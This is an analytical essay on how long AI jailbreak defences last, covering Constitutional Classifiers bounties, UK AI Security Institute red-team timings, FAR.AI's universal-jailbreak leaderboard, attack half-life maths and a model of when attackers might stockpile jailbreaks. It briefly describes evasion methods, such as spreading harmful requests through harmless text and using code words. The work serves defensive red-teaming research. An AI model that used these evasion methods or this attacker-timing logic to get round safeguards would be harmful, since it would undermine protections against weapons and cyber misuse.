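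Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer one reason why explanations matter. They trained models on documents about their intended principles before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents described. A set of examples is usually consistent with several rules, and the earlier documents seem to influence which rule the model learns. Similarly, a model that has only seen refusals of present-tense requests could have learned to refuse harmful requests in general, or only those phrased in the present tense.

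Neither study tested jailbreaks, so it remains to be seen whether a model with better-understood principles is also harder to trick.

Safety gains can disappear between one version of a model and the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested persuasive rewordings of harmful requests, with one attempt per request and no feedback. These rewordings succeeded 3.0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5, but 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. An automated search that kept refining its prompts did only slightly better against Fable 5.1, at 8.75%. The comparison between models is rough because they didn't all face the same set of attacks, and Fable 5's low rate may be partly due to its classifiers.

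## Measuring how long protection and attacks last

How long a system stays unbroken in calendar time depends on how hard a jailbreak is to find, measured in expert hours, and how many people are looking for one. A safeguard that takes an expert 100 hours to break may therefore hold for two months or for an afternoon. A developer can raise the number of hours by improving its safeguards, but it has much less control over how many people search.

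### Hours of work and days of waiting

Suppose finding a jailbreak takes $H$ hours of skilled work on average. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, $N$ people working independently for $w$ hours a day can expect to wait $H/(Nw)$ days. With $H=100$ and two hours a day each, the numbers are:

| Searchers | Expected total work | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 50 days |
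| 10 | 100 hours | 5 days |
| 100 | 100 hours | Half a day |

Extra people add less than this because their ideas overlap, as AI agents' ideas do. Bug bounties for ordinary software give some evidence of how much less. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models a bug bounty in which the rate of new discoveries falls with the number of attempts $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.4}$. The total number of flaws found then grows as $n^{0.6}$, so ten times as many attempts find about four times as many flaws. The exponent for jailbreaks could be quite different.

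Published figures also mix individual and group search hours. If 100 people each search for an hour and one succeeds, that person spent one hour but the group spent 100. The group's total is the better estimate of $H$. Counting only the successful person's time makes the safeguard look weaker than it is.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have had some of the longest public tests of this kind. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, described its aim by asking, "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?" (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 2025).

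In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the constitution is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes example prompts and answers for each category, and software translates them, rewords them or puts them in the style of known jailbreaks. Two classifiers are trained on these examples. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through.

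For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 were active over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

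Nobody got all ten answers. Nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six questions, but when the researchers required full detail, none succeeded on more than five. Many of the best attempts exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software bug, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A real attacker could have used that bug too, so it was a weakness in the system even if the classifier wasn't at fault.

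If a success takes $H$ hours on average, the chance of no success in 4,720 hours is $e^{-4720/H}$, which is below 5% when $H$ is less than about 1,600. The bounty is therefore good evidence that these participants would have needed more than 1,600 hours on average, but it can't support a much higher figure.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Alex Robey, who had developed SmoothLLM, took part and found that it often refused basic questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic then trained an improved version to block chemical weapons content. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%, and cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, this version had been tested only against machine-generated attacks, whereas people had spent thousands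 of hours attacking the prototype.

A public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons followed from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

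One system held for two months in the bounty and the other for five days in the challenge, but much of the difference comes from how many hours a day people spent attacking them. The bounty attracted about 80 hours of work a day and the challenge about 530. At the bounty's pace, the challenge's 3,700 hours would have taken more than six weeks. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is also consistent with an average of anywhere from roughly 700 to over 100,000 hours per jailbreak.

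The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and patched the weaknesses those users found.

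### The January 2026 successor

Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of the updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers found weaknesses in that generation of classifiers. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless text. Others got the model to answer in substitute words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The output classifier couldn't interpret these words because it never saw the prompt.

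The main change was a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more computation, so the researchers added a lighter first check. In the final system, this check is a probe that applies a simple formula to hidden states the model has already computed, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The table compares four versions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

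| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals on live traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the bounty | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computing are clearly large. The final system's refusal rate is also much lower than the 0.38% of early 2025, although the previous generation in this table had already cut it to 0.073%.

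The gain in robustness is less certain because red-teamers found so few flaws. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage version, red-teamers would find an average of about 1.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about half the time. Even if it were as weak as the previous generation, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty rules and questions also changed between some of the tests.

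Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the person who found its one high-risk flaw needed 30 hours. The four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took their finders an average of 27 hours each, and the single one against the next version took 100. These times exclude the hours of people who searched and failed. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak against the final system, which, by the same reasoning as for the 2025 bounty, suggests that finding one would take at least 580 hours on average. This lower bound is weaker than the prototype's 1,600 hours only because people spent less time on the test.

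The number of hours also depends on who is searching and what tools they use. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that only needs to see how a system responds. CNAS considers it the start of a period in which jailbreaks became easier to find again. An estimate based mostly on manual searching may be far too high for a team with an automated attack like this.

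### Expert time at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading models since late 2023 and found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

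The institute's experts spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, whereas the later system required a new one. Part of the fortyfold increase may therefore come from blocking known attacks. Blocking them still helps, since most would-be attackers can't invent a new jailbreak, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

Progress has also been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, said jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in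 robustness, and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much work companies put into their defences.

The 2026 results are less precise:

| System | Area | Time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed system | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Later unnamed system | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | Hours for single answers, days for longer tasks |
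| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The patch lag for that jailbreak is therefore unknown. CNAS takes the Fable 5 figures from Anthropic's own model documentation. The figures don't contradict Anthropic's statement that testers had found no universal jailbreak, because CNAS doesn't call the Fable 5 jailbreak universal.

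Safeguards may have improved a good deal even though the times in the table level off at about seven hours, because the later tests were harder to defend against. These tests covered cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart. The institute also had better attack methods by then, and for GPT-5.6 it could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. To separate the effects of better safeguards and better attacks, the institute would have to attack old and new systems with the same tools.

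Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that researchers had recently found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They were probably referring to these tests. In its account of the tests, OpenAI mentions several such jailbreaks, some of which worked during long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

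OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours, which is about 80 years on one GPU but only 70 hours on 10,000 of them. Spending more money can speed up an automated search much more easily than a search by experts, who are scarce.

### Universal jailbreaks from public techniques

An attacker may not need experts if the target is a less protected model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention research that found "tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks" in two of four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the original report, written by a FAR.AI team that included Gleave.

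They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums. These techniques could form more than 100 million combinations. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats).

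| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by experts | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if any exist |

Expert guidance raised the share of universal combinations against Grok 4.5 from about 6% to 77%. The experts hadn't tailored their set to any one model, so a more targeted attempt might do better. For cybersecurity alone, a random search of Grok cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All these costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

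Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials is good news, but it doesn't rule out ones made from the same techniques. The true share could still be up to about 0.3%, or as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks if the trials were a fair sample of 100 million combinations.

Timm and colleagues also excluded all methods that adjust their prompts to suit the target's responses, and these include the strongest known attacks. This probably explains why the AI Security Institute could break GPT-5.5 in six hours when FAR.AI's combinations all failed against it.

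New versions didn't always improve protection. In the expert tests, ten combinations were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. The four companies' models were available at the same time, so a person refused by Fable 5 could try Grok. For a task that either model can do, the exposure window depends on the one with weaker safeguards.

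### Attack half-life

If attacks fail at a constant rate and a share $s$ of them still works after $t$ months, their half-life, the time by which half have stopped working, is

$$h=-\frac{t\ln 2}{\ln s}.$$

If 60% still work after six months, for example, the half-life is about 8.1 months.

A constant failure rate is a strong assumption, as the old forum prompts show. The change in average success rates that Shen and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5 can serve as a rough substitute for $s$. The half-life is then more than eight years based on March to June 2023, less than two months based on June to November, and about three months based on the whole period. These estimates differ so much because most of the decline came with a single update.

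A proper estimate would need a record of many attacks with the following information:

- the date when each attack first worked, including attacks that nobody has published;
- regular retests on the same deployed product, with the same harmful requests and enough attempts to tell a block from bad luck;
- a fixed rule for when an attack counts as having stopped working;
- separate results for the exact prompt and for reworded versions.

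The record must also include attacks that still work when testing ends. Suppose a tester follows 20 attacks for six months, and eight stop working after an average of 2.9 months. That average understates how long a typical attack lasts, because the other 12 each survived for at least six months. The 20 attacks worked for a total of about 95 months during the test, with eight failures, which gives a half-life of $95\ln 2/8$, or 8.2 months.

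Separate results for reworded versions matter because a technique can keep working after a particular prompt stops. Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques instead of copying prompts because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. A prompt might have a half-life of weeks while the technique keeps working for years, as the past-tense attack did.

Nobody seems to have published such a record for current models. 0DIN, a security site that runs known jailbreaks against many models, has something close. In its rankings, 492 of 1,385 test attacks (36%) succeeded on GPT-5.4, and 309 of 1,683 (18%) succeeded on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures compare models with each other, and the number of test attacks varies. Dated results from repeated scans of one product would be much more useful for estimating a half-life. Developers are best placed to collect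 them because they have the reports, the dates of their fixes and old jailbreaks to rerun, but they don't publish statistics on how long fixes take.

### When an attacker might wait

Published tests could overestimate safeguards if the best attackers are holding back. In July 2026 the essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* offered a simple model of why they might. Someone with a secret jailbreak can use it today or save it for a more capable model, at the risk that it stops working in the meantime. If the attacker waits $d$ months, the expected value compared with using it today is

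$$U(d)=2^{-d/h}\left(1+\frac{d}{T}\right),$$

where $h$ is the half-life and $T$ is the time in which model capability doubles. The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value, so the jailbreak is worth twice as much after one doubling and three times as much after two.

To find the best delay, take the logarithm of $U$ and set its derivative to zero:

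$$\frac{1}{T+d}=\frac{\ln 2}{h},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-T\right).$$

The essay uses 4.3 months for $T$, based on the evaluator METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. With that value, waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than $4.3\ln 2$, or about 3 months.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works | Value compared with use today |
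|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.90 |

The 22% gain at a half-life of six months is modest and depends heavily on $T$. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months or faster. With $T=8$ and the same half-life, the best delay is about three weeks and the gain falls to 0.3%.

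The assumption about value matters even more. If the value doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of growing by a fixed amount, the formula would become

$$U(d)=2^{\,d(1/T-1/h)}.$$

There would then be no best delay. An attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than $T$ would gain by waiting indefinitely, and any other attacker should use theirs at once. Someone who only wants help that today's models can give has no reason to wait. The essay acknowledges that value may level off or grow faster than it assumes.

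A more serious problem is that the formula compares using a jailbreak once now with using it once later. An attacker could do both. Suppose using it today gives a value of 1 and carries a probability $q$ of exposing it, so that it can't be used again. Using it now and, if it survives, again at the best later time is worth $1+(1-q)U$, compared with $U$ for waiting. Using it now is better whenever

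$$q<\frac{1}{U}.$$

Using a jailbreak is justified at any risk of exposure below 82% if its half-life is six months, or below 53% if its half-life is a year. The essay's claim that use makes a jailbreak easier to discover is plausible, but the risk would have to be very high to justify leaving a short-lived jailbreak unused. Occasional, careful use seems more likely than pure stockpiling, and the essay itself suggests that some groups may only be limiting their use.

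Jailbreaks are also especially likely to fail when a company replaces the model, which is what the attacker is waiting for. If a jailbreak would be twice as valuable on the next model, waiting is better than using it now only if it has more than a 50% chance of working on that model. This threshold is the same however many months away the release is.

A jailbreak's half-life would also shorten if more people were searching for jailbreaks. Suppose the half-life is six months, and half of the failure rate comes from other people finding and reporting the same jailbreak. If automated discovery multiplied that half by ten, the half-life would fall to about five weeks, and the attacker would do better not to wait.

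The essay gives no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though secrecy would make such evidence hard to get. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. The essay also suggests, with less reliance on the formula, that people with strong cybersecurity skills may not bother to attack language models until the models become useful enough to them. $N$ and the average skill of attackers would then both rise as models improve, and an unchanged safeguard that had held for a year could fail quickly.

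### Lessons from secret software flaws

Governments and criminals stockpile secret flaws in ordinary software. The essay cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, that it takes about five years for someone to discover and disclose half of such flaws. At a constant rate, a stockpile would lose about 13% of its flaws each year, while a stockpile of jailbreaks with a half-life of six months would lose 75%.

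With a five-year half-life, the timing model gives a best delay of almost seven years, and waiting that long is worth nearly eight times as much as immediate use. Using the jailbreak now as well as later would be justified only if the risk of exposure were below 13%. Stockpiling makes much more sense under these conditions, but there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to jailbreaks of commercial chatbots.

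Old code can stay in use for many years, whereas AI companies replace their leading models several times a year. An attacker who exploits a software flaw may leave no trace that the software's maker can see, but someone who jailbreaks a hosted model has to send the prompt to the developer's computers, where a classifier or a later search of the records may find it.

Software patches also take time to reach users because each system has to install them, a delay that hosted chatbots don't have. Lohn and Jackson estimate that for about half of software flaws, it takes around 100 days for half of the affected systems to install the patch. In their model, only 19% of systems are protected 30 days after a patch comes out, so attackers can keep using a flaw long after it is public.

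The analogy works better for techniques than for exact prompts. Blocking a jailbreak may leave the underlying weakness in place, so a stockpile of techniques could last much longer than a stockpile of prompts. Jailbreaks for open-weight models last longest, because developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.
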